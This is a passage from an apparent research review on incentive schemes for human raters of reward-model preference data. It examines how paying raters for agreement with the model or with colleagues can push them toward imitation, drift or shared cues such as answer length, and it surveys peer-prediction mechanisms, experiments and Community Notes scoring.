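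The experiment did not reward workers for agreeing with GPT-4, so paying for matches would add to this effect. Seeing the suggestions also inflated the model's apparent quality. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed and mistaken tags, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided majority and 0.79 against workers who had seen its suggestions. The number of excerpts tagged with one theme, people basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) found a similar convergence when the same annotators first worked alone and then edited a language model's labels. Agreement among them rose sharply and the mix of labels changed. Practice may explain part of the rise, but the model's own labels showed no similar shift.

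Those tasks left room for opinion, so accepting a suggestion was not necessarily a mistake. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) used a more objective task in which some of the AI labels were wrong. When annotators had to correct every label they marked as wrong, they made fewer corrections and let more errors through. People who viewed AI favourably missed more errors than sceptics. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. If these bonuses don't stop people from accepting wrong suggestions, rewards for agreeing with the model are likely to make the problem worse.

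### Chatbots as a substitute for reading

Even without any history of feedback, a rater can guess the reward model's label by pasting the question and both answers into a chatbot and asking which is better. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, chatbots and reward models shared some preferences that people lacked, notably for vague answers. But chatbots chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about half for people and a similar share for reward models. A chatbot's choice is therefore probably a useful but uneven guide to a reward model's label.

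*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) gives the best-known early estimate of chatbot use by paid workers. It puts the share of workers who used a language model at 33% to 46%, among those asked to summarise scientific abstracts on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Summarising is tedious for people and easy for chatbots, so these workers had good reason to use one.

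Later estimates vary widely by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded keystrokes, pasting and tab-switching during a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They suspected chatbot help in under 10% of 50 participants on Prolific and over 80% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. All participants had approval rates above 98% on their platform, so a high rate was little assurance that someone wasn't using a chatbot. The samples were small, and the logs are better evidence of pasting than of where the pasted text came from. Asking Prolific participants not to use AI reduced the number of suspected cases to zero.

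Self-reports are also hard to interpret. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users in which nearly a third said they had used language models in some of their survey work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) found that 44 of 100 researchers who had paid crowds for free-text answers reported seeing chatbot use. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some less experienced researchers had missed chatbot use in their own data.

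*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of AI use in paid online studies. It matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users who also worked on Prolific to 712,930 paid submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of the submissions, with no detectable rise over the period, but 68% of the workers had used it for at least one. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% admitted using AI on a study when asked directly, and 14% did when asked by a method that hid individual answers. About 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If the 408 workers were typical of weekly users, over 40% of the people surveyed would have used AI on a study, so many seem to forget or conceal it.

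Just 21 of the 408 workers accounted for 64% of the chatbot-assisted submissions. A project with a few hundred raters might therefore have only a handful of regular chatbot users, but they could still do a lot of damage if the operator gave them extra weight for matching the model.

About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, the format that preference comparisons use. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, almost exactly the same rate as for the others. They also paid for all 60 assisted submissions where the instructions had clearly banned AI and a payment decision was on record. Chatbots could save these workers time, but agreeing with a model generally earned them nothing extra, so the 1% figure is weak evidence of what would happen under match pay. It may be too low even for Prolific, since the study covered only ChatGPT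 and most donors also used other AI services.

Professional raters use chatbots too, though nobody has published how common this is. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed contractors who worked on ChatGPT's answers and obtained internal documents that forbid AI use. Two of the contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI. Mercor, a company that supplies such workers, said it removes anyone it catches. Reviewers look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) consider text detectors a poor fit for labelling tasks, because a choice between two answers contains no wording to inspect.

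### Imitation, drift and learning

Suppose a rater's match rate climbs from 62% to 90% over three months. The rater may be imitating the model on purpose, choosing A while thinking B is better. The rater may instead have drifted, which means that after hundreds of corrections they now sincerely believe the long, confident answer is better. Or the rater may have learned the project's guidelines, which the people who trained the reward model had also learned.

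The match rate doesn't show which of these explanations is right. A rater and a model that are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, agree on about 90% of pairs. The imitator in the running example also agrees with the model on about 90% of pairs, though its choices are right only 66% of the time. An operator who knew how often the model was right could spot a match rate too high for an honest rater, but would need trusted answers to know that. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that an operator who sees only the reports can't tell careful judgments from signals that take little effort without further assumptions.

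Other evidence would help. The table sets out what each explanation predicts.

| | Deliberate imitation | Drift | Learned guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating when agreement no longer affects pay | Returns to the rater's own view | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Pairs where the model breaks the guidelines | Follows the model | Follows the model | Follows the guidelines |
| After the operator installs a different model | Changes once the rater learns its labels | Changes slowly | Stays the same |

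An operator who wants to know whether raters add anything will learn most from pairs on which the model breaks the guidelines. The rewritten answers of Bharadwaj and colleagues are one source, because the only real difference between the two versions is padding, flattery or some other cue. Unscored ratings are better for catching deliberate imitation, provided the rater believes they are unscored. Repeating old pairs could reveal drift, but only with many pairs, since people often choose differently the second time for no obvious reason.

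Timing and keystroke logs can reveal that a rater never scrolled through the answers, but they are less informative about drift in a rater's standards. In the study by Schroeder and colleagues, the workers who adopted GPT-4's tags spent no less time than the unaided group, failed no more comprehension checks and felt more confident in their answers. This looks more like sincere acceptance than cheating. It doesn't show that their standards had changed, because neither this experiment nor the one by Francis and colleagues tested whether the effect lasted after the suggestions were removed.

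Feedback can also teach raters to judge better, if it comes from a better source than the model's own labels. Min and colleagues simulated an inexpert rater, Bob, and an expert, Alice. They used influence functions to find which of Bob's labels moved a reward model away from Alice's judgments, then adjusted his labelling strategy to match hers more closely. Such feedback still needs checking. When the same method flagged 100 labels in a real preference dataset as probably biased, human reviewers judged only 47 of them to be mistakes. A rater who accepted every flag would have changed 53 labels that the reviewers did not judge to be mistakes.

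Drift is harder to correct than imitation. A scoring rule can reward an imitator for reporting what they really think, but a rater who has drifted already does. The operator would have to prevent drift, for example by hiding the model's labels until the rater has chosen and by training raters on expert decisions.

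## How groups of raters settle on uninformative answers

When an operator keeps retraining the reward model, a habit that many raters share can become the best-paid way to answer, even if nobody planned it. The simplest version of this problem predates reward models and comes from schemes that pay people for agreeing with each other.

### Paying people to agree

*Output agreement* means rewarding two people when they give the same answer. Von Ahn and Dabbish coined the term for games like their 2004 ESP Game, whose players labelled more than 100 million images.

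Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, worked out what strategic players reveal in such a game. Players tend to report *common knowledge* rather than what they know privately. Common knowledge means facts that both players know, that each knows the other knows, and so on without end. A player who recognises a woodcock may still type "bird", because the partner may not know the species.

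An *equilibrium* is a pattern of answers in which no player can gain by changing only their own answer. Waggoner and Chen prove that, for any question and any pattern of knowledge, there is an equilibrium in which both players give the best answer that common knowledge supports. Both can work out that answer, so they always match, and a player who gave any other answer would be paid less.

They also prove that no scheme without access to true answers can guarantee anything more detailed unless it assumes something about what people know. Suppose one rater is an expert and the others have learned nothing about the items. The others' reports can't vary with the item, so the report that pays the expert best on one item pays best on every item. The expert therefore loses nothing by giving that report every time.

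Two raters can settle on uninformative answers even when both know something about which answer is better. In an example from Waggoner and Chen, restated here for raters, answer B is better 60% of the time, and the first rater always knows which answer is better. The second rater can tell that B is better only on the 25% of items where it is obvious. On the rest, A is slightly more likely to be better, at 53%, so the second rater says A. When B is better, the first rater expects the second to say A 58% of the time, and so says A to match. The second rater then expects A every time and always says A, even on the 25% of items where both raters are certain that B is better.

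This chain of reasoning ends better when players estimate a number and lose pay according to the squared distance between their estimates. They then arrive at the average that common knowledge supports, an intermediate answer they can't give when they must choose between two options.

### Two stable patterns

In the running example, every rater sees the cue and knows that the others see it, while careful judgments are private. The cue is therefore the raters' only common knowledge about a particular pair. It points to the better answer 66% of the time, so in the equilibrium that Waggoner and Chen guarantee, everybody follows the cue.

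Honest judgment happens to be an equilibrium here too. Two honest raters agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), which makes 68%. An honest rater and a cue-follower agree 59.6% of the time (0.8 × 0.66 + 0.2 × 0.34). Two cue-followers always agree. If the operator pays 1 for each match, a rater's average pay minus effort is:

| | Partner judges honestly | Partner follows the cue |
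|---|---|---|
| Rater judges honestly | 0.630 | 0.546 |
| Rater follows the cue | 0.596 | 1.000 |

If only one rater switches, that rater loses 0.034 by following the cue in an honest group and 0.454 by judging honestly in a cue-following group. But each member of the cue-following group earns 1.00, compared with 0.63 in the honest group.

Following the cue is an *uninformative equilibrium*, a stable pattern in which raters ignore the quality of the items when they answer. The cue's answer is right more often than chance, but it gives the operator no information beyond the reward model's label.

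The honest pattern is also much more fragile. If the operator pairs raters at random and some follow the cue, a rater does better by judging honestly only while more than 93% of the others are honest. The threshold would still be 83% if careful reading took no effort. A few people who start choosing by length could therefore give everyone else a reason to do the same.

Even this narrow margin depends on the simplifying assumption that a careful rater reaches a plain verdict of A or B. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies raters whose impressions come in degrees. In its example, each rater's impression of an essay is a number, the sum of a quality that all raters perceive and noise specific to that rater. The quality and the noise each follow the standard bell curve, centred on zero.

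Suppose the teacher asks raters to pass essays when their impression of the quality is above 0.1. A rater with an impression of 0.11 should pass the essay. But some of that impression is probably noise, and the chance that another rater's impression also exceeds 0.1 is only 48%, so a rater rewarded for agreement does better by failing the essay. Once raters just above the line do this, the effective line moves up, perhaps to 0.13, and raters just above the new line face the same choice. In the end everyone fails every essay. A line at exactly zero is an equilibrium, but any small shift away from it starts the same drift.

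The same reasoning applies to comparisons if the number is how much better the longer answer seems than the shorter one. The fair threshold for choosing the longer answer is then zero. A slight shared preference for longer answers moves the threshold below zero, and raters who care only about matching will drift toward choosing the longer answer every time.

### The same game with a delay

Raters don't need to coordinate to imitate a frozen reward model. In the running example, an imitator earns 0.90 and an honest rater earns 0.57, regardless of what other raters do.

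If the operator keeps retraining the model on new ratings, raters are in effect playing output agreement with the colleagues whose ratings trained the current model. Suppose everyone follows the cue for a month and the next model learns to predict those ratings perfectly, so that its label is always the cue's answer. Imitators, who used to match the model 90% of the time, now match it every time. An honest rater's match rate falls from 62% to 59.6%, and the model's own accuracy falls from 70% to 66%.

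Honest ratings can sustain themselves in the same way. Suppose everyone judges carefully, raters' errors are independent, and the next model learns to pick the answer most raters would choose in each pair. With many raters, that model would almost always be right. An honest rater would match it 80% of the time and earn 0.75 after subtracting effort, compared with 0.66 for a cue-follower.

Matching raters against such a model would require fewer of them to be honest than matching them against a randomly chosen colleague. On pairs where the cue misleads, honest raters choose the better answer 80% of the time and cue-followers never do. The better answer therefore wins a majority if more than 62.5% of raters are honest, whereas random pairing needs 93%. The 62.5% threshold is a best case because it assumes that the model learns to recognise quality as easily as length. The first model also already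 tends to agree with the cue, so match pay encourages raters to follow the cue before their honest ratings have had a chance to improve the model.

The delay also makes it easier for raters to find a shared answer. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) describes a safeguard in the ESP Game, which gave players a new random partner for each image so that no pair could build up a convention. A retrained reward model works against this kind of safeguard because new raters can learn the convention from their match scores without meeting the people who started it.

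### Why reports alone can't guarantee that honesty pays best

Output agreement is the simplest form of *peer prediction*, a family of methods that score raters by comparing them with each other when the operator doesn't have the right answers. Designers of newer methods accept that uninformative equilibria exist, and try to make sure that the honest equilibrium gives raters the highest reward. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that such guarantees depend on the assumption that each rater has only one piece of information about each item. But students who grade each other's essays, for example, can also quickly see an essay's length, formatting and number of grammatical mistakes.

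Two theorems cover any method that calculates pay from raters' reports alone, works for any group of three or more, and needs no advance knowledge of how raters' information is distributed. Under such a method, some signals are *elicitable*, meaning that there is an equilibrium in which everyone reports them. The pay in that equilibrium depends on the signal's statistical pattern, such as how often each value occurs and how often two raters see the same value, regardless of whether the signal relates to quality.

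By Theorem 1, every such method has some situation in which the honest equilibrium does not pay every rater the most.

1. Look for two elicitable patterns, F and F′, such that every rater earns at least as much by reporting a signal with pattern F, and at least one rater earns more.
2. If there are none, honest judgment can't have this advantage over a cheap signal either, and the theorem already holds.
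3. If there are, imagine a situation in which careful judgments follow pattern F′ and a cheap signal follows pattern F. The method receives only reports and can't tell which signal they came from, so raters do better by all reporting the cheap one.

Theorem 2 also accounts for raters' effort and reaches a stronger conclusion. If careful judgments and the low-effort signal follow the same pattern, both equilibria pay raters the same, but the honest one leaves every rater worse off because it requires careful reading. For every method, there is therefore a situation in which every rater would prefer the uninformative equilibrium.

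Both theorems show only that, for each method, honesty pays worse in at least one situation. A method could still pay honest raters best on items where careful raters agree with each other more closely than raters who rely on any low-effort signal. Preference comparisons are unlikely to be such items, because careful people often disagree about which of two answers is better but nearly always agree about which is longer.

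The proofs also suggest that an operator might avoid this problem by using the answers themselves as well as the ratings. A reward model processes both, so an operator could measure length and discount it. But the operator would have to decide in advance which features are easy to judge, while raters could coordinate on any feature they noticed. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend scoring some ratings against trusted answers instead.

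### The trick-or-treat experiment

An uninformative equilibrium may exist in theory even if people never reach it. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) describes the first controlled experiment on whether they do, in which nearly 2,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk played 861 games.

In the games' Halloween story, a group of children visits one of two houses, chosen at random, without knowing which. At one house 20% of the sweets are M&M's, at the other 70%, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one sweet and then tells a clown which kind it was. The clown can't check, and pays each child by comparing the children's claims. A child who gets an M&M has reason to think the others probably did too, so honest claims can form an equilibrium.

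Players first had to pass a quiz on the rules. In the four versions with peer prediction, groups of three or four then played 20 or 30 rounds together. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' claims in earlier rounds. Each player received $1 plus a bonus equal to their average reward per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50. In a fifth version, people played alone for a flat $0.90 per round.

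| Payment rule | Pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Games that settled on one claim | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match one other player, M&M's pay more | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% on M&M's | About 5% or fewer |
| Match one other player, both claims pay equally | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Four players, unanimity unstable | $0.90 | $0.80 | None | None |
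| Four players, unanimity pays badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | None |

Under the first rule, the share of games in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. The second rule paid both claims equally, but players still settled on claiming gummy bears. Gummy bears made up 55% of the sweets overall, and players explained in an exit survey that they had noticed they were more common and used this to coordinate.

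The two four-player rules paid most for agreeing with some of the other players but not all. This prevented nearly all unanimous claims but didn't make people honest. Under the third rule, more than half the players followed a strategy close to random guessing. Only 20% were honest throughout, and no group settled on honesty. With flat pay, two thirds of players were honest in all 20 rounds.

Gao, Mao and colleagues had to infer players' strategies, because an honest player and one who always claims M&M's make the same claim when the sweet is an M&M. They used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method, to estimate which strategy each player was following in each round and when the player changed it. They also used a simpler check, finding the round after which every claim fitted one equilibrium, and got almost identical results.

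Lehmann points out that players had many rounds in which to learn from each other, which favoured coordination, and that telling the truth took no effort, which favoured flat pay. The people on flat pay also saw nobody else's claims. Their honesty is therefore weak evidence that raters on flat pay would read two long answers with care. However, repetition and feedback are normal in rating projects, and players needed very little of either, since a typical game lasted five minutes.

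### Experiments in which people stayed honest

Other experiments found more truthful reporting, but most of them did not test how people respond to the payment rule itself. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown list three studies from 2011 to 2014 in which people reported truthfully under peer prediction. Lehmann reviews a larger set and finds that researchers usually told people that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining the payment rule. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method.

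Telling people that honesty pays works well on its own. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the donation was hypothetical, but gave 44% when it was real. Among people who were told that honesty paid, the hypothetical figure was 47%. The effect would probably have been much the same with any payment rule behind the statement, or with none. But the statement is true only if other people are honest and the method's assumptions hold. If it is false, raters who check their match scores every week could find out.

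Another experiment by Weaver and Prelec is more relevant because it left out the statement. Participants said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones, and saw their score change after each answer. They claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the survey went on, which suggests that people can learn from feedback to answer honestly as well as to coordinate.

The closest parallel to match pay is a study by Karger and colleagues (2021), which Lehmann also describes. They recruited 1,284 people on Prolific to make forecasts. Some learned that they would earn most by predicting the forecasts of a separate team with an excellent record. These people forecast more accurately than people with no incentive for accuracy. They were about as accurate as people paid on the real outcome, and they spent as much time and consulted as many sources.

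Like raters scored against a frozen reward model, they could predict the reference answer but not change it. They probably researched the question anyway because they had reason to think the expert team knew better than they did, and because research was the best way to predict the team's answer when no easier signal was available. In the running example, by contrast, the rater is more accurate than the model, and the cue predicts the model's label 90% of the time.

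Peer prediction may also work well outside experiments. Garcin and Faltings (2014) found in *Swissnoise* that it could perform about as well as prediction markets on a public opinion-polling platform. But Lehmann considers the overall evidence for peer prediction sparse and weak, and doesn't yet recommend using it in practice.

### Raters who learn from their pay

Most theory about peer prediction assumes that raters reason their way to an equilibrium. Real raters are more likely to try different strategies and keep using those that earn well. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, study two such raters, Alice and Bob, who judge each of a long series of items as 0 or 1. On each item, a rater can report their judgment, report its opposite, or report a fixed answer of 0 or 1 regardless of their judgment.

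The payment rule is a simple form of chance-corrected agreement. Alice gains a point if her report matches Bob's on the same item and loses a point if it matches Bob's report on the previous item. Bob's pay works the same way.

A common standard for successful learning is that a rater has *no regret*, meaning that, in the long run, their average pay is at least as good as any single option would have earned against the same partner. This standard is too weak to rule out uninformative answers. Feng and colleagues prove that, whatever the payment rule, two raters can meet it while ignoring the items completely and following a sequence of answers they fixed in advance.

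The main theorem gives a better result for raters who choose based on how much each option has paid them in total so far. It assumes that they are more likely to choose options with higher totals, and that they choose an option almost every time once its lead is large. If items are independent and the judgments of the two raters, Alice and Bob, tend to agree, then with probability one they will eventually either both report honestly or both report the opposite.

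Under the payment rule, Alice's total for always saying 1 never moves more than one point from zero, because she gains a point whenever Bob says 1 and loses it on the next item. The same limit applies to her total for always saying 0. Her totals for honest and opposite reports add up to zero, so at any time at least one is zero or higher, and she chooses that option at least a quarter of the time. If she is mostly honest while Bob mostly reports the opposite, both lose points until one of them switches. Once both have a large total for honest reports, honest reports keep earning points and their lead grows.

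The original NeurIPS 2022 version lacked a condition that the proof needs. The revised version requires the chance of choosing an option other than the leader to fall fast enough as the leader pulls ahead. Without this condition, both raters still become almost certain to choose the same informative option on any given item, but they might never entirely stop choosing other options. The simulations add little support for the theorem because their signals don't satisfy its assumption about agreement.

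An operator with a few known answers could tell honest raters from raters who reverse every answer. A more serious limit is that the four options don't include following a cue. Points earned by following a cue that changes from item to item don't cancel as points from always saying 1 do, so the proof doesn't cover a group that learns to choose the longer answer.

Plain output agreement subtracts nothing from the payment for matching, so raters who learn from their earnings abandon honest judgment more easily. Suppose raters in the running example start by using three strategies equally often: judging honestly, following the cue, and always answering A. Following the cue then earns an average of 0.70, always answering A earns 0.67, and honest judgment earns 0.54 after deducting effort. Raters who do more of what has paid best will give up honest judgment first.

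### Community Notes and its safeguards

Community Notes is a public example of a version of this game, since it scores users against a status computed from their own ratings. Matching the status gets a user past the 0.66 cutoff for the second round of scoring and also helps them earn the right to write notes. Social Media Today quotes an announcement by Twitter (now X) that new contributors must earn a "Rating Impact" of at least 5 before they can write notes. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), rating impact is still one of two measures that every contributor has. An August 2025 copy of the Community Notes source code also still bases raters' scores on how well their ratings match the notes' scores.

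According to the 2024 Community Notes documentation, a rating counts toward a user's score only if it is made before the note's status appears. It must also come within 48 hours of the note's creation, because X publishes all rating data after that. If a note switches between Helpful and Not Helpful, ratings from before the latest switch count. According to the documentation, these rules reward quick rating and stop people from raising their scores by rating old notes with clear verdicts. Late ratings still affect the note's status as much as early ones do.

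The algorithm labels a note Helpful only if people with different points of view support it, which makes the note's status harder to forecast. A user can't just predict what their own political side will like, and has to look for cues that appeal to both sides, such as a link to a widely trusted source.

Users can also choose which notes to rate. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that most notes never leave the status Needs More Ratings, and ratings on those notes don't count toward a user's score. A user who wants a high score therefore does best to rate notes with an obvious verdict, even though those notes least need another rating.

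The cutoff could also help an uninformative pattern last. Suppose the users are like the raters in the running example. If the status were always right, honest users would match it 80% of the time and cue-followers 66%, so both groups would pass the cutoff. If the status always followed the cue, cue-followers would match it every time, but honest users would match it 59.6% of the time and fail. The second round would then compute the final status without them.

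## Discounting agreement that was to be expected

Raters who all give the same answer to every item always match, even if they read nothing. Designers of peer prediction have mostly responded by changing how they reward matches. Some subtract the agreement that two raters would reach without looking at the item. Others give a smaller reward for matching on an answer that most people give anyway. Both changes remove the reward for constant answers and random clicking, but they do much less to discourage raters from relying on cues such as length, which point to different answers on different items.

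### Subtracting chance agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed a score that many later methods build on. Each rater reports one of two answers, A or B, and nothing else. The operator compares the rater with a colleague who judged the same item. The operator also takes one of the rater's answers to a second item and one of the colleague's answers to a third. The score is

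(1 if they agree on the shared item, otherwise 0) − (1 if their answers to the two different items agree, otherwise 0).

The second term estimates how often the two raters would agree if their answers did not depend on the items. Raters who always say A agree on the shared item, but their answers also match when they rate different items, so they earn 0. Raters who flip coins also earn 0 on average, even if they weight the coins to match the true share of A answers.

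If raters are right with probability p and A is the right answer on a share s of items, two honest raters earn an average of

2 × (2p − 1)² × s × (1 − s).

In the running example this is 0.18, the 68% agreement between honest raters minus the 50% they would reach by chance. Pay shrinks when the right answer is easy to guess in advance. If A were right on 90% of items, the same raters would earn only 0.065. An operator comparing two answers can avoid this by randomizing their order, which keeps s near one half.

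Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest judgment is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays any rater more. This holds even if raters differ in accuracy and change strategy from item to item, and the operator doesn't need to know how accurate anyone is. The operator must multiply the score by enough to compensate raters for their effort, but the running example doesn't require this because 0.18 already exceeds the effort cost of 0.05.

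The proof assumes that items look alike before anyone reads them and that raters don't know whom the operator will compare them with. It also assumes that a rater who makes no effort does no better than a coin flip, which rules out signals that raters could pick up without effort.

### More than two ratings

When a preference form asks how much better one answer is, simple chance correction can reward raters for merging neighboring ratings. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) shows this with graders who mark essays from one to five. A grader who thinks an essay deserves a one expects colleagues to give it a one or a two more often than usual. If all graders report a one whenever they think an essay deserves a one or a two, they gain more from the extra matches than the correction takes away.

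Chance correction is safe from this only if one rater's grade makes every different grade less likely than usual from another rater. Shnayder and colleagues tested this condition on 325,523 peer grades from 17 online courses, covering 104 questions. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

Their remedy, *correlated agreement*, widens the definition of a match. For each pair of grades i and j, it uses

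Δ(i, j) = P(one rater sees i and the other sees j on the same item) − P(i) × P(j).

A positive Δ means that two grades occur together more often than they would by chance, and the score counts them as a match. A one might therefore match a two but not a five. The rater still reports only a grade, and the score still subtracts a match on two different items from a match on the shared item. With two possible answers, the score is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's.

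A rater's average pay is the sum of the Δ values for every pair of judgments that the raters' reports turn into a match. When raters report honestly, this sum includes every positive value and no negative ones, so no strategy can pay more on average. If a rater gives every item the same grade, the sum is made up of whole columns of the Δ table. Each column adds up to zero, so that rater's average pay is zero.

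Shnayder and colleagues call this guarantee *informed truthfulness*. Honest reporting earns a rater at least as much as any other strategy and strictly more than ignoring the items, but it can tie with less informative strategies. If "much better" and "slightly better" match the same grades, a rater loses nothing by treating them as one grade. About half of the course questions had at least two grades that overlapped like this.

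The operator needs to know only which Δ values are positive. With enough ratings, the operator can estimate this from the reports, using one half of the items to define matches for the other half. The guarantee is then approximate, and the number of items required grows with the cube of the number of grades.

### Paying more for rare answers

In *Peer Truth Serum*, Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017) divide the reward for a match by how common the answer is. The rater again reports a single answer, and earns 1 / R if it matches a colleague's and nothing if it doesn't. R is that answer's share of all earlier reports, and the operator publishes it.

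Suppose raters label chatbot answers as harmful or acceptable, and 20% of past labels say harmful. One rater finds an answer harmful and estimates a 45% chance that a colleague will agree. Under output agreement, the rater does better by saying acceptable, which has a 55% chance of matching. Under the peer truth serum, saying harmful earns an average of 0.45 / 0.20 = 2.25, while saying acceptable earns 0.55 / 0.80 = 0.69. A rater who hasn't read the answer expects 1 from either label. The operator can subtract 1 from everyone's pay so that this rater earns nothing on average.

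The method assumes that raters start with the same expectations about how common each answer is, and that a rater who settles on an answer raises their estimate of its share by a larger factor than their estimate of any other answer's share. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, as long as the published shares are close to what raters expect. In this example, raters who expect 20% of labels to be harmful would stay honest if the published share were between about 16% and 24%.

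If the published shares are further off, raters may report an answer just because its published share looks too low. Faltings and colleagues call such misreports helpful, because they move the published shares towards what raters believe. But everyone reporting the same answer is also an equilibrium, since a lone dissenter matches nobody. If all raters reported "harmful", a match would earn 5 at first. As those labels accumulated, the reward would fall towards 1, which a rater can expect without reading anything.

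The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, compares an answer's popularity with what the raters themselves predicted. Lehmann explains that each rater reports two things: their own answer and the share of raters they expect to give each answer. The score for an answer is

log(actual share / average predicted share),

using the geometric average of the predictions. A second score rewards accurate predictions. The operator doesn't need to know what raters believed beforehand, because the predictions supply that information.

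The running example shows how this can reward a minority view. Suppose the cue points to A but B is better, and a large crowd judges the pair carefully, so that about 80% of raters say B. Raters who judged B better predict that 60% will say so, because they know the cue favours A, while those who judged A better predict 27%. The average prediction for B is 51.4%, so B scores log(0.80 / 0.514) = 0.44, using natural logarithms. A scores −0.81 because it is less common than predicted. Before seeing the result, a rater whose judgment goes against the cue expects to score 0.15 by reporting that judgment and −0.47 by reporting the cue's answer.

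If everyone followed the cue instead, they would all predict 100% agreement and get it, so each answer would score log(1), which is 0. The truth serum therefore doesn't reward following a cue that everyone openly shares. Careful raters in the running example average 0.12 for their answers. The score for predictions reduces this somewhat, but the operator can give that score a small weight.

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) summarises Prelec's result that, with an infinite number of raters, honesty is an equilibrium with total pay at least as high as in any other equilibrium. The result also requires raters to start from the same beliefs. A preference project with a few raters per pair is far from meeting the first condition, and every rater would have to make a forecast for every pair.

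A later version works with as few as three raters, but Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that its raters can earn the maximum by all giving the same answer. Even the original doesn't stop raters from reporting quick impressions that they form privately. Suppose each rater skims both answers and correctly identifies the more fluent one 90% of the time. Nobody can fully predict these impressions, so a crowd that reported them would average 0.15 for their answers, more than careful raters earn.

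### Why garbling a judgment can't raise the score

Kong and Schoenebeck found that these scores have a common basis. Each pays a rater for *mutual information*, a measure of how much one rater's report tells you about another's. One version adds up, over every pair of answers x and y,

|P(x, y) − P(x) × P(y)|.

Here P(x, y) is the chance that one rater reports x and the other reports y on the same item. If the reports are unrelated, every term is zero. If there are only two possible answers and the raters' reports are positively related, the total is twice Dasgupta and Ghosh's average score, so it is 0.36 for two honest raters in the running example.

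Mutual information obeys the *data-processing inequality*. If X is a rater's judgment, Y is a colleague's report and M is any rule for turning the judgment into a report, then

MI(M(X); Y) ≤ MI(X; Y).

Reversing some answers, merging grades or adding random noise cannot make a rater's report more informative about Y than their judgment was. In the running example, a rater who reverses 10% of their answers at random earns 0.144 instead of 0.18 when paired with an honest colleague. A rater who flips a coin on half the pairs earns 0.09.

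With many items, an operator can estimate the mutual information between raters' reports and pay raters according to it. Honest reporting then pays at least as well as any other way of basing reports on one's judgment, whatever the other raters do. But raters who consistently swap A and B earn just as much, because their reports carry the same information under different labels. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that a truthful payment method with no advance knowledge of raters' beliefs can't pay honest raters more than raters who swap labels.

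The inequality compares a judgment with altered versions of the same judgment. A rater who reports which answer is longer has replaced their judgment of quality with different information rather than altering it, and that information may predict a colleague's report far better. Kong and Schoenebeck's extension of their framework to include effort assumes that a rater who makes none receives a signal unrelated to anyone else's. Length breaks this assumption because all raters see the same two answers.

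### What happens when raters share a cue

The table applies Dasgupta and Ghosh's correction to the running example. The first two columns of numbers compare a rater with a colleague who uses the same strategy. The last two use the reward model's label in place of the colleague's answer.

| | Agreement with colleague | After correction | Agreement with model | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
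| Honest judgment | 68% | 0.18 | 62% | 0.12 |
| Always A | 100% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Following the cue | 100% | 0.50 | 90% | 0.40 |

Raters who always say A earn as much as cue-followers under plain match pay, but nothing once expected agreement is discounted. The discount lowers pay by the same 0.50 for honest raters and cue-followers, so cue-followers still earn 0.33 more than honest raters after subtracting the cost of effort.

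The correction fails to detect imitation because it measures agreement between answers to different items. The longer answer is sometimes A and sometimes B, so a rater who picks it will agree with a colleague or the model only by chance across different items, but almost always on the same item. The score rises when the two sets of answers vary together, whether they vary with quality or with length.

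Following the cue is just as stable as it was under output agreement. Honest judgment still pays best only if more than 93% of the other raters are honest, so a trusted rater who judges honestly would have to be the colleague more than 93% of the time. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, any chance of meeting such a colleague, however small, makes careful judgment essentially the only equilibrium once the operator scales up the pay. This works because effortless answers earn nothing from anyone in their model, whereas here following the cue earns 0.50 from other cue-followers.

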